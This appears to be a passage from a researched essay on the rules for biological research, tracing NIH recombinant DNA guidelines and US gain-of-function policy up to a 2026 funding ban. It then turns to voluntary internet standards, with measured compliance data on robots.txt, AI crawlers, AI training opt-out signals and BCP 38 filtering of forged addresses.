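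Most experiments now needed less containment, and the NIH exempted those it thought least hazardous. But the agency also gave outsiders more say. The advisory committee had started with 14 members, all scientists, and had added two laymen in 1976 at its own suggestion. It grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. The secretary of the NIH's parent department now appointed the members, as the NIH's director had done before. Every local biosafety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

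The 1978 revision therefore relaxed the laboratory requirements but strengthened oversight. Fredrickson connected the two changes, writing that critics wanted to exact "a more generous tax in procedure" if research was to go ahead. He thought the extra safeguards at least meant that the fiercest critics could not complain that nobody had consulted the public.

Anyone could now propose an amendment. The NIH would publish it at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee would debate it in public and vote, and the director would decide. This made later revisions more open and much faster. The NIH amended the guidelines about every three months from then until 1982, mostly to exempt more experiments, lower containment or drop requirements for prior approval.

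In April 1981 two biologists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code of practice, cutting containment for most experiments and abolishing all penalties for breaking the rules. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and helped to write the Asilomar statement. A working group rejected the voluntary code, and Baltimore returned in September with a compromise, which the committee modified and published. The working group's chair, Susan Gottesman, proposed an alternative that would relax and simplify the guidelines but keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH money and still require advance approval for some experiments. The committee chose Gottesman's version in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3, and the NIH adopted it that April.

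In 1981, one of the people who had most wanted precautions in 1974 wanted to make them optional, but the funder's committee refused. The majority was so large that the scientists on the committee must have largely agreed with the outsiders, so the presence of outsiders cannot alone explain the result. Work with E. coli K-12 was already exempt by then, so keeping the penalties had little effect on most laboratories.

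### Companies outside the NIH's reach

In January 1980 the NIH added a section to its guidelines on voluntary compliance by private companies. Companies could now register their experiments, ask for advice and have the NIH check that their biosafety committees met the requirements. The agency also promised to protect trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered committees. The guidelines required approval for certain experiments in cultures larger than ten litres, and some companies requested it so that they could produce human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. The NIH approved these requests after review.

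Johnson told Congress in 1982 that most industries had decided to comply. That is difficult to check, because a registered committee is weak evidence of what a company's staff did in the laboratory. Companies also had practical reasons to cooperate. In January 1980, on the day the NIH republished its guidelines, Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a bill that would have required anyone the guidelines did not cover to notify the government of their genetic engineering. Companies could not have known that Congress would take no action on it. The government was also looking for ways to use the existing powers of its drug and environmental regulators against private laboratories, which Fredrickson considered a helpful alternative to a new law. Voluntary compliance was less burdensome than legal regulation, and the burden shrank each time the NIH relaxed the rules.

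### Learning from evidence or protecting research?

In Fredrickson's view, scientists had faced a danger they could not measure, paused, gone ahead carefully and relaxed the rules as they learned more. He mainly regretted that the political reaction had obstructed this process. "Uncertainty of risk, however, is a compelling reason for caution", he wrote, and he expected scientists to face the same choice again in other fields.

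Susan Wright, a historian of science, gave a less flattering account in *Molecular Politics* (1994), which compares Britain and the United States. Wright argued that scientists had a strong interest in avoiding outside control and got to define the problem. They treated it as a technical matter of containment, which left out questions such as military use and made them the natural judges of the rest. Wright also thought that supporters of the research had made the Falmouth results sound more reassuring than they were. The participants broadly agreed that K-12 itself was unlikely to cause an epidemic, but some still worried that it might pass recombinant DNA to wild bacteria, which survive much better.

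Wright also emphasizes commercial interests and foreign competition. Biologists were founding companies, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms. Researchers in each country could point to looser rules abroad, and they had some basis for doing so. Singer notes that the British guidelines of 1976 prohibited no experiment outright, though they defined the lower containment levels somewhat more strictly than the American guidelines did. Neither Fredrickson nor Johnson lists foreign competition among the reasons for relaxing the guidelines.

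The dates partly support Wright. The NIH did not propose its formal programme of risk assessment until April 1979, four months after it lowered containment for most experiments. The first big relaxation rested mainly on expert meetings and what scientists already knew about the bacterium. Fredrickson's aims also went beyond safety. He was convinced that the country needed no new regulator besides the advisory committee, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, and he opened its deliberations partly to win public support for genetic research.

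Fredrickson has the better case on the size of the danger, though. By 1983 scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Strict precautions could explain the early part of that record, but laboratories have cloned genes in K-12 without the special containment since the 1981 exemption, and the NIH has kept the exemption.

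Scientists wanted looser rules for their own benefit, but they were probably right that K-12 was safe, and the NIH published their evidence, which made it fairly easy to check. Wright's account is more convincing on who made the decisions and which questions they left out. In June 1982, for example, the committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons, arguing that an international treaty already covered it.

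### Environmental release and gene therapy

The committee's work then shifted from bacteria in the laboratory to organisms released outdoors and genes inserted into patients. The 1976 guidelines had prohibited any release into the environment. The NIH later allowed releases after case-by-case review, and in 1994 it ended the committee's review of them. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1994) explains that the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency were already responsible for approving such releases. Researchers therefore still needed permission, but from legal regulators instead of the committee.

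The same notice made the guidelines stricter for some researchers. The original containment levels suited microbes in laboratories, and local committees had asked what to require for greenhouses of modified plants or barns of modified animals. The NIH added separate levels for plants and animals. Work on them had begun in 1986 and took eight years, during which the agency amended other parts of the guidelines 16 times.

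In 1994 the NIH began to approve some experiments in gene therapy, which introduces genetic material into patients, without a full committee review. In July 1996 it proposed to abolish the committee and give up its own power of approval. NIH (1997) reported that the proposal drew 71 written comments from patient groups, companies, ethicists and others. A revised plan from NIH (1996) kept the committee but cut it from 25 members to 15 and ended its approval of individual experiments. NIH (1997) put the changes into force. The Food and Drug Administration still had to authorise each trial, but it reviewed them largely in private, whereas the committee had debated proposals in public. The committee went on discussing unusual cases until 2019, when the NIH ended the committee's review of gene-therapy protocols, renamed it and broadened its advisory role.

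The NIH has also tightened the guidelines for new techniques. NIH (2024) clarified the minimum containment and added institutional duties for research on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population because more than half of an organism's offspring inherit them. Unlike an escaped K-12 bacterium, which would probably die out, an escaped insect with a gene drive might pass its modification on to a whole species.

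### The proposed replacement

The NIH is now preparing to replace the guidelines. In September 2025 it launched an initiative to "modernize and strengthen" biosafety oversight, with plans to address risks beyond recombinant DNA. It held six regional listening sessions and received more than 200 comments, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, and on August 19, 2026 it published a draft. (Its restrictions on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous are a separate policy.)

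The current guidelines apply because of how scientists made an organism, whereas the draft would apply because of the danger it poses to people. A natural virus can be far more dangerous than a K-12 bacterium with a mouse gene, yet only the techniques of genetic engineering bring research under the current guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes the aim as covering all biohazards "while removing red tape for low-risk research". A comparison by NIH (2026) lists the main changes:

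| Subject | Current guidelines | Draft policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials covered | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Also natural human pathogens, toxins and prions | Harder |
| Modified plants | Some experiments need local approval | Outside the policy | Looser |
| Local review | The committee must review as a body | One member may approve listed low-risk research | Looser |
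| Lowering containment | The NIH must approve | The NIH approves first requests for the two highest risk groups; local committees decide the rest | Looser |
| Accident reports | Significant accidents go to the NIH; the public can request the reports | Minor accidents stay with the institution, which must post all reports online | Mixed |

Institutions would also have to give the NIH a written assurance that they will comply, and renew it every four years. As in 1978, the NIH is reducing precautions for research it considers low-risk while making oversight more public. Since June 2025, it has required local committees to post their minutes online.

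The draft would also cover more privately funded work. Under the 1994 text, an institution had to apply the guidelines to all its recombinant DNA research if the NIH paid for any of that research. The draft would require an institution with any NIH funding to apply the policy to its other biohazard research too, whoever paid for it. A company without NIH money would still be free to ignore the policy, as in 1976, and the NIH is asking how to encourage such organisations to comply voluntarily.

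The rules could again cover work with mouse genes in E. coli K-12 if the NIH or a local committee decided that it posed a "known or potential risk to human health". Even then, the draft would let a single committee member approve research on modified microbes from the lowest risk group, which includes K-12.

The public comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and by early December the NIH had not issued the final policy. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the existing guidelines will remain in force until at least June 2027.

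## Gain-of-function research: from a voluntary pause to a funding ban

Biologists relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA within a few years of writing them, but the US rules on gain-of-function research have become much stricter since 2012, although the government loosened them once. They began when influenza researchers voluntarily stopped their experiments for a year, and they now include a ban on federal funding.

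### The researchers' own pause

In 2011, two teams with NIH funding announced that they had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever passes from one person to another. But it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Supporters argued that the studies had identified mutations that could make the wild virus more dangerous. Critics feared an escape or deliberate misuse.

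In January 2012, leading influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The month after the pause ended, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the researchers had wanted to give the scientific community time. Each laboratory decided whether its own experiments counted, and nobody could punish a laboratory that carried on.

When the researchers ended the pause, they argued that it had achieved its aims in countries that had since set conditions for the work. They advised colleagues who depended on US funding to wait, because the US government had not finished setting its conditions. The researchers resumed work because governments had made decisions about the risk, although nobody had shown during the pause that an escape was less likely or less dangerous than people had feared.

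### Federal review and the 2014 funding pause

The government had started to write its own rules during the pause. In March 2012 it told federal agencies to check the research they funded for "dual use" work, meaning work whose results someone could also use to do harm. The policy applied to 15 dangerous microbes and toxins, including H5N1, and to seven kinds of result, such as making a microbe spread more easily. In September 2014 a further policy made universities and other research institutions carry out the first review. NIH (2014) gave them a year to set this up. Reviewers could ask for precautions or changes, and the research could then continue.

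In the summer of 2014, several accidents came to light in government laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. On the NIH campus, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Although none of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, in October the White House paused funding for experiments that scientists expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered.

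What the pause covered depended on how the NIH applied the definition. One NIH grant paid for research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where scientists combined parts of different viruses and found that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Critics later argued that the pause should have stopped this work. Others answered that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the scientists had not made it more transmissible. The NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the review that replaced it applied to the work.

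### A narrow review replaces the pause

After a formal assessment of the risks and benefits, the White House published guidance in January 2017 that let agencies fund the paused research again if they set up a special review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, set one up that December under a framework usually called P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight). No other agency did. Two specialists quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought P3CO's principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

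P3CO applied to research that would create, transfer or use an enhanced version of a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A department panel weighed the risks and benefits, but it reviewed only proposals that a funding agency referred to it. The NIH had referred four by July 2025, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Researchers changed three or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. Over roughly the same period, the NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the dual-use list.

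Britschgi (2025) is harsher, writing in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel let almost every project through unmodified. GAO's account is more convincing because it relies on the department's published record of each case. It is still unclear whether there were four referrals because the review deterred dangerous proposals or because it missed them. When an NIH committee decided that a proposal needed the panel's approval, the researchers could instead drop the risky part or submit something else, and HHS never published how many did.

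### The 2024 policy that never took effect

Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the government's expert advisers on biosecurity began discussing further reforms in January 2020, then put them aside to work on the pandemic. When they resumed, their proposal alarmed many scientists. The final policy of May 2024 was narrower than the proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), though it still covered more research than before.

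The new policy merged the dual-use rules and P3CO into one system with two categories. Category 1 was dual-use research, and its list of agents grew from 15 to include every pathogen and toxin that federal law already restricted, plus all of the NIH's highest risk group and most of the next one. Category 2 was research that might produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Research counted even if the work began with a harmless microbe, and the resulting disease only had to be moderate to severe. The institution, the funding agency and in some cases the agency's parent department would review such a project.

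Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He regretted that the public would learn so little about individual projects. The funding agencies would also still decide which of their own projects needed the toughest review.

### From review to prohibition

Universities had prepared for the new system to start on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace that system within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order also called for agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until then. Two days later, the NIH stopped accepting applications for such research. In June,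 NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) extended the restrictions to existing grants.

In July the NIH suspended 40 projects. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, 虎嗅网 reports, and almost none concerned viruses. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the NIH had halted standard experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that the NIH's virology staff had "nullified" the order by failing to report dangerous projects. The NIH said it strongly supported the order. If Ebright is right, the rules were stricter on paper than in practice. But a vague definition could have produced a similar list even if nobody resisted the order.

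The 120-day deadline passed on September 2, 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the NIH on the drafts, said officials disagreed about how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The White House released the policy on July 28, 2026, nearly 11 months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven results, such as making the agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects. These results closely resemble those in the 2012 dual-use policy, which required only a review and covered only 15 agents.

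Research that might produce one of these results, but isn't expected to, falls into a separate category called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Experts must consider the result more than a remote possibility. The government can still fund this research after a review with several steps:

1. The lead researcher declares in writing whether the proposal falls into either category.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps to analyse its risks and benefits.
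3. A single federal board, which serves all the funding agencies, checks that the research won't cross into the banned category. It should normally give its recommendation within 90 days.
4. The funding agency makes the decision.

The board can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared to be outside both categories. If a project unexpectedly starts to look like banned research, the scientists must stop and report it within 24 hours. Institutions as well as researchers can lose federal money for up to five years, and the government may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the whole institution.

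### One flu study under each set of rules

Suppose a university team asks the NIH to fund a study of whether a modified strain of H5N1 could spread between mammals. The table shows what would happen to the proposal at each stage.

| Rules | Who decides | What happens to the study | Penalty for ignoring the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause, 2012 | The researchers | The team is expected to wait | None |
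| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | The NIH, later with the university | It can go ahead with precautions | Possible loss of federal funds |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | The White House sets the scope; the NIH applies it | No new money | Possible loss of federal funds |
| P3CO, 2017 | The NIH, after advice from the HHS panel | It can go ahead if the panel finds it acceptable, perhaps with changes | Possible loss of federal funds |
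| 2024 policy (never in force) | The university, the NIH and HHS | It can go ahead after a Category 2 review | Possible loss of federal funds |
| Executive Order 14292, 2025 | The White House sets the scope; the NIH applies it | The NIH refuses the application | Possible loss of federal funds |
| July 2026 policy | The NIH, with the federal board reviewing doubtful cases | Banned | Loss of funds and up to five years without new ones |

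The team would have had to stop in 2012, could have applied again under P3CO and can't get federal money now. If it instead proposed to study a natural strain without trying to change it, its eligibility for funding under the 2026 policy would be less certain. The virus might still adapt during the study, so the proposal could count as potential dangerous gain-of-function research and go to the federal board.

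Similarly, projects that the NIH suspended in 2025 will stay suspended until the board exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy's deadlines for these steps fell in October and November 2026.

### Why the government changed its mind

The 2014 pause was partly a response to evidence from accidents at the CDC. The CDC is one of the country's leading public health laboratories, so its mistakes suggested that containment could fail even with trained staff and good equipment. That made the escape of an enhanced virus more plausible, although none of the accidents involved one.

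Accidents explain the later changes less well. GAO reviewed the literature and found no illness or outbreak definitively traced to gain-of-function research of this kind. That is only mildly reassuring, because institutions report accidents under different rules and nobody collects all the reports.

Covid-19 had a clearer effect, although the advisers were already discussing reforms in January 2020, before anyone had declared a pandemic. The pandemic delayed that work, then strengthened the argument for covering more viruses, because a virus that killed only a small fraction of the people it infected had caused a global disaster. Wherever the virus came from, that is a good reason to worry about pathogens that might have been too mild to fall under P3CO.

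The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 matters more for the ban. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and NIH director Jay Bhattacharya had both asserted that gain-of-function research in Wuhan created the virus. A House subcommittee concluded in a December 2024 report that a laboratory or research accident was the likely source, but its minority members considered a natural origin an equally open possibility. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, one thought that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another thought a laboratory accident possible.

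The government chose to review such research in May 2024 and to prohibit it in May 2025. No finding in between settled whether the research had killed millions of people. The people in charge had changed, and the new ones viewed the same disputed evidence differently. Anyone who believes the research did kill millions has an obvious reason to ban it, and even a modest chance that it did would justify more caution.

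Both parties have tightened the rules and relaxed them. The Obama administration imposed the 2014 pause and also wrote the guidance for ending it. Trump's first administration reopened funding under P3CO, Biden's widened the review, and Trump's second administration banned the research. Party politics explains Trump's decision to abandon the 2024 policy one day before it took effect better than it explains this overall pattern. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the White House also released the ban the day before Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's best-known infectious disease official, testified at a contentious Senate hearing, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

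The government could make all of these changes because it controls research funding. A president can change the conditions of grants without a vote in Congress, which has considered several bills on gain-of-function research but had not passed an overarching biosafety law when the order was signed. The government used the same control to pause funding in 2014 and restore it in 2017. Control of funding therefore explains how far and how quickly the rules could change, but not why they became stricter or looser.

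Biologists eventually had good evidence that experiments with E. coli K-12 posed little danger. They have no comparable evidence about enhanced flu viruses, and they disagree about what the research is worth. Seven of GAO's eight experts agreed that it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one called the advances incremental. Only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. People who accept all the facts in GAO's report could still disagree about whether to fund the flu study.

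### Objections to the ban

The microbiologists' main complaint is that the policy is vague. ASM (2026) objected that the definitions are broad, the line between "dangerous" and "potential" dangerous research is ambiguous, and the penalty for getting it wrong is high. This combination could discourage scientists from doing research that the government would allow. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further, telling journalists in a report republished by 虎嗅网 that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

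Lipsitch's criticism carries particular weight because he has supported stricter rules for years. He cautiously welcomed the executive order in 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but he told reporters quoted by SEJ that agencies could apply the final policy in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive. A footnote to the policy helps explain why, because it calls for reviewers to weigh a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against its possible harm to society. One agency might decide that these benefits put a project outside the banned category, while another might ban the same project.

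Critics also question whether a ban makes anyone safer. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect and treat disease. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap the new federal board would fill and who would choose its members. The funding agencies will set up the board, and government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts, so it is independent of the scientists whose work it reviews but less independent of the government that funds them.

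The government replies that the policy leaves most research alone. HHS said that scientists could still develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests under strong safeguards, and that judging research by its possible consequences was better than relying on a short list of pathogens. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) called this approach a "paradigm shift". Biosafety Now's *More ASM propaganda*, a polemic against the society, accuses it of defending gain-of-function research in general when the dispute is only about the dangerous part.

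That last point is fair, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about vagueness, because scientists have to know which part is dangerous before they apply for funding. A list of pathogens is easy to check but also easy to evade, because it omits anything nobody thought to include. A rule based on consequences is harder to evade, but it requires people to predict what an experiment will do. The 2025 suspensions suggest that NIH staff, working from a similar definition, found such predictions difficult. The agencies' guidance could remove much of the uncertainty if it includes examples of what is allowed.

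### Research outside the ban

The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, which the ban does not cover. A company that has never taken a federal grant could still carry out the flu study with its own money. It would have to register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates anyone who possesses certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. The program requires safety and security plans, and the government can fine those who break its rules, but it covers only listed agents. It had 226 registered organisations in 2023.

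A university or other institution with any federal life-science funding must check all its research against the new definitions and report privately funded work in either category to the government every year. The policy urges institutions to stop privately funded work of the dangerous kind but doesn't forbid it. The government does not require companies without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, but "strongly" encourages it. It warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for grants or contracts.

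The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee approved in September 2025, would not close this gap, because its board would review only high-risk research that applies for federal funding. The Congressional Research Service also warns that restrictions on public money could push scientists towards private laboratories or countries with looser rules. If that happened, the ban would reduce government-funded risky research more than it reduced the risk.

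Research done entirely on computers, including designing new forms of a pathogen, is also exempt unless it involves a foreign organisation or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once scientists propose to make the organism. Making it would often require ordering synthetic DNA, and a separate policy, issued in November 2026 under the same executive order, requires federally funded scientists to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that suppliers with only private customers can still skip the checks and save the cost. Both policies call for a review at least every four years, and a later president could replace either without asking Congress.

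## Internet protocols: published rules and measured compliance

The IETF's standards depend on programmers and network operators choosing to follow them, because the IETF, unlike the US government, has no research grants to withhold. Those choices leave traces on the live network, so researchers can often measure compliance there much more directly than inside a laboratory.

### robots.txt: asking crawlers to stay out

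A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically, for example to build a search index. In 1994 Martijn Koster proposed that site owners list the pages they wanted crawlers to avoid in a text file called robots.txt. Suppose a newspaper wants to allow search engines but not GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. Its file would name GPTBot and add the line "Disallow: /", which covers the whole site. The newspaper could add a second group of lines, headed with an asterisk, asking all other crawlers to avoid only the "/drafts/" folder. Each crawler follows the group that names it, or the asterisk group if none does.

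The IETF made the robots.txt method a proposed standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, keeps the original method and adds instructions for errors and saved copies. If the file doesn't exist, a crawler may fetch anything on the site. If a server error makes the file unreachable, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. It should not normally rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours. The standard contains many MUSTs, but it describes a site's rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor" and states that they "are not a form of access authorization", so a crawler that ignores them can still fetch the site's pages.

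The text has therefore barely changed, but many site owners who once would have used it mainly to limit the load on their servers now use it to keep their work out of AI training. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tracked 51,605 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024. More than 10% barred AI crawlers by name, mostly in an early surge. A few later lifted the ban, probably because they had sold licences to AI companies.

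Ordinary sites object to AI training much less often. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five Central European countries in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Default settings of web platforms and hosting companies produced 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country, so many owners had not made the choice themselves. When a company switched the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on.

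Those rates are a poor guide to what owners want. When Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Lawenda also took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, a public web archive that omits sites that block its crawler. In Slovakia, where the full register of domains is public, the archive's list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

### Do AI crawlers obey?

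Liu and colleagues also set up their own sites to test which AI crawlers followed the rules. Seven of the eight that visited did, including those of Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but ByteDance's did not.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, found less consistent compliance in early 2025. They made the robots.txt file on one busy university site stricter every two weeks. They first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, then to stay within one section of the site, and finally to keep out altogether. The table gives the percentage of each bot's behaviour that complied.

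| Bot | Wait 30 seconds | Stay in one section | Keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bots, on average | 62% | 31% | 26% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, fetches pages for users) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple, search) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, search) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

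Kim and colleagues concluded that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. The average compliance rates fit that conclusion, but the way compliance was measured exaggerates the pattern. Many bots already waited 30 seconds between requests before anyone asked them to, and a bot that made a single request counted as compliant. The averages also give more weight to bots that make more requests, so a crawler that reads the ban and leaves counts for less than one that ignores the ban and fetches a thousand pages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers fully obeyed the total ban.

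Apple's crawler obeyed robots.txt in one study but rarely obeyed it in the other, possibly because it was using an old copy of the file. Each version was up for only two weeks, and fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers that Kim and colleagues observed checked the file again within a week.

Both studies identified crawlers largely by the names sent with their requests. Anyone can send requests under Googlebot's name, and Kim and colleagues found 18 bots with some traffic from suspicious networks. Only 33 of the 9,103 requests under Googlebot's name came from such networks, although the university's security software may have already removed other impostors. Crawlers disguised as ordinary browsers are harder to measure because they aren't counted in the figures for AI crawlers.

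In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI services questions about pages on websites the researchers ran. They put a unique tag in each web address so they could identify which service made each visit, whatever name it used. Between September and November 2026, the fetcher of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented itself as a browser and sent requests from more than a thousand networks. Neither it nor OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, requested robots.txt. Anthropic's equivalent had read the file within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests.

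The test sites barred no programs, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI or xAI broke a ban. But a program that never reads robots.txt can obey it only by chance, unless it learns the rules some other way. This looks like a change for OpenAI, because ChatGPT-User obeyed the bans in both earlier studies. Kim and colleagues also recorded OpenAI's promise to respect robots.txt. By 2026, according to Chen and colleagues, the company's position was that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person starts the visit.

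OpenAI's narrower reading of RFC 9309 is an example of what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, since the wording hasn't changed. The RFC defines crawlers as automated clients and doesn't mention visits that a user requests. OpenAI has an argument for treating these visits differently, since nobody expects a person's browser to check robots.txt. However, a person using a browser sees the publisher's page and its advertisements, while a ChatGPT user may read only the answer. Nobody has shown that these visits do publishers less harm than other crawling, so new evidence doesn't explain the narrower reading. The change also affects a growing share of traffic. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data in which crawling triggered by users grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

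Even a complete record of crawler visits would not show how companies use pages they have already collected. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) reports that many chatbots kept returning material from test sites after the sites had barred crawlers or gone offline. Only Duck.ai stopped in both cases. The others had probably collected the material earlier, when the rules still allowed it.

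### The attempt to write a rule for AI

A site owner can use robots.txt to ask a crawler not to fetch a page, but not to permit indexing while refusing AI training. The IETF set up a working group in January 2025 to fill this gap. The group expected to finish by that September, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), but its final call for comments brought unexpected objections. Notes from a later IETF meeting describe the group as "back to square one".

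In March 2026, the working group's chairs proposed dropping the most disputed terms and standardising a minimal version. According to IETF minutes, they repeated that they were not creating any technical enforcement. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page set August 2026 as the new target for two documents. One had already expired as a draft, and the other, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Thomson, 2026), was still a draft on August 19.

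In late October, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI then moved ahead of the group and announced plans to support a simpler opt-out from training, Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. The proposal came from an Anthropic employee. In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley suggests that site owners write an ordinary robots.txt group and put a purpose, such as AI training, where a crawler's name normally goes.

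A publisher could then opt out of training at all four companies with one entry, instead of keeping track of each company's crawlers. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains that the signal governs how companies use content, not whether their bots may fetch it. It would therefore not resolve the dispute over ChatGPT-User. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that the companies have given different dates for starting to honour the signal and remain free not to.

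### Forged addresses: a filter that protects everyone else

Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's address, but the sender can write in a false one. An attacker can put a victim's address on small queries to thousands of servers that give long answers, and the servers then flood the victim with replies. In 2000 the IETF recommended in BCP 38 (for "Best Current Practice") that the network where a packet starts drop it if the sender couldn't legitimately use the address it carries. This is much harder to check further along the route.

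The filter stops a network's customers from sending forged packets, but it doesn't stop forged packets from arriving from other networks. Suppose there are 1,000 similar networks, and each filter costs its network $10,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of damage, spread evenly over all 1,000. If only one network installs a filter, it saves $100 and ends up $9,900 worse off. If every network installs one, each saves $100,000 for its $10,000. The incentives are the same as in the two-firm game, but retaliation is harder because a forged address hides which network failed to filter.

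The Spoofer project, run by the research group CAIDA, checks which networks filter forged packets by asking volunteers to install a program that tries to send such packets from their own connection. In November 2026, CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* listed 777 networks that volunteers had tested over the past year. At least some forged packets got out of 202 of them, or 26%. These figures exclude tests from behind home routers and similar devices that rewrite addresses, because those devices can stop a forged packet even when the network has no filter.

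In a post published by the Internet Society (2013), the project's researchers estimated that about 25% of networks allowed forgery. The volunteers have changed since then, so a difference of one percentage point is not meaningful, but there is no sign of real progress in 13 years. Most networks do filter, as BCP 38 recommends, but adoption has never been complete, and neither the text nor the practice has changed much.

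CAIDA's figure also covers only networks where somebody volunteered, which may be better or worse run than the rest, and it counts a small network the same as a giant one. When CAIDA counts blocks of addresses instead, about 15% allow forgery. Neither percentage measures how much harm filtering prevents because, according to the Internet Society post, an attacker doesn't need many open networks to do damage. Filtering by three quarters of networks therefore prevents much less than three quarters of the harm.

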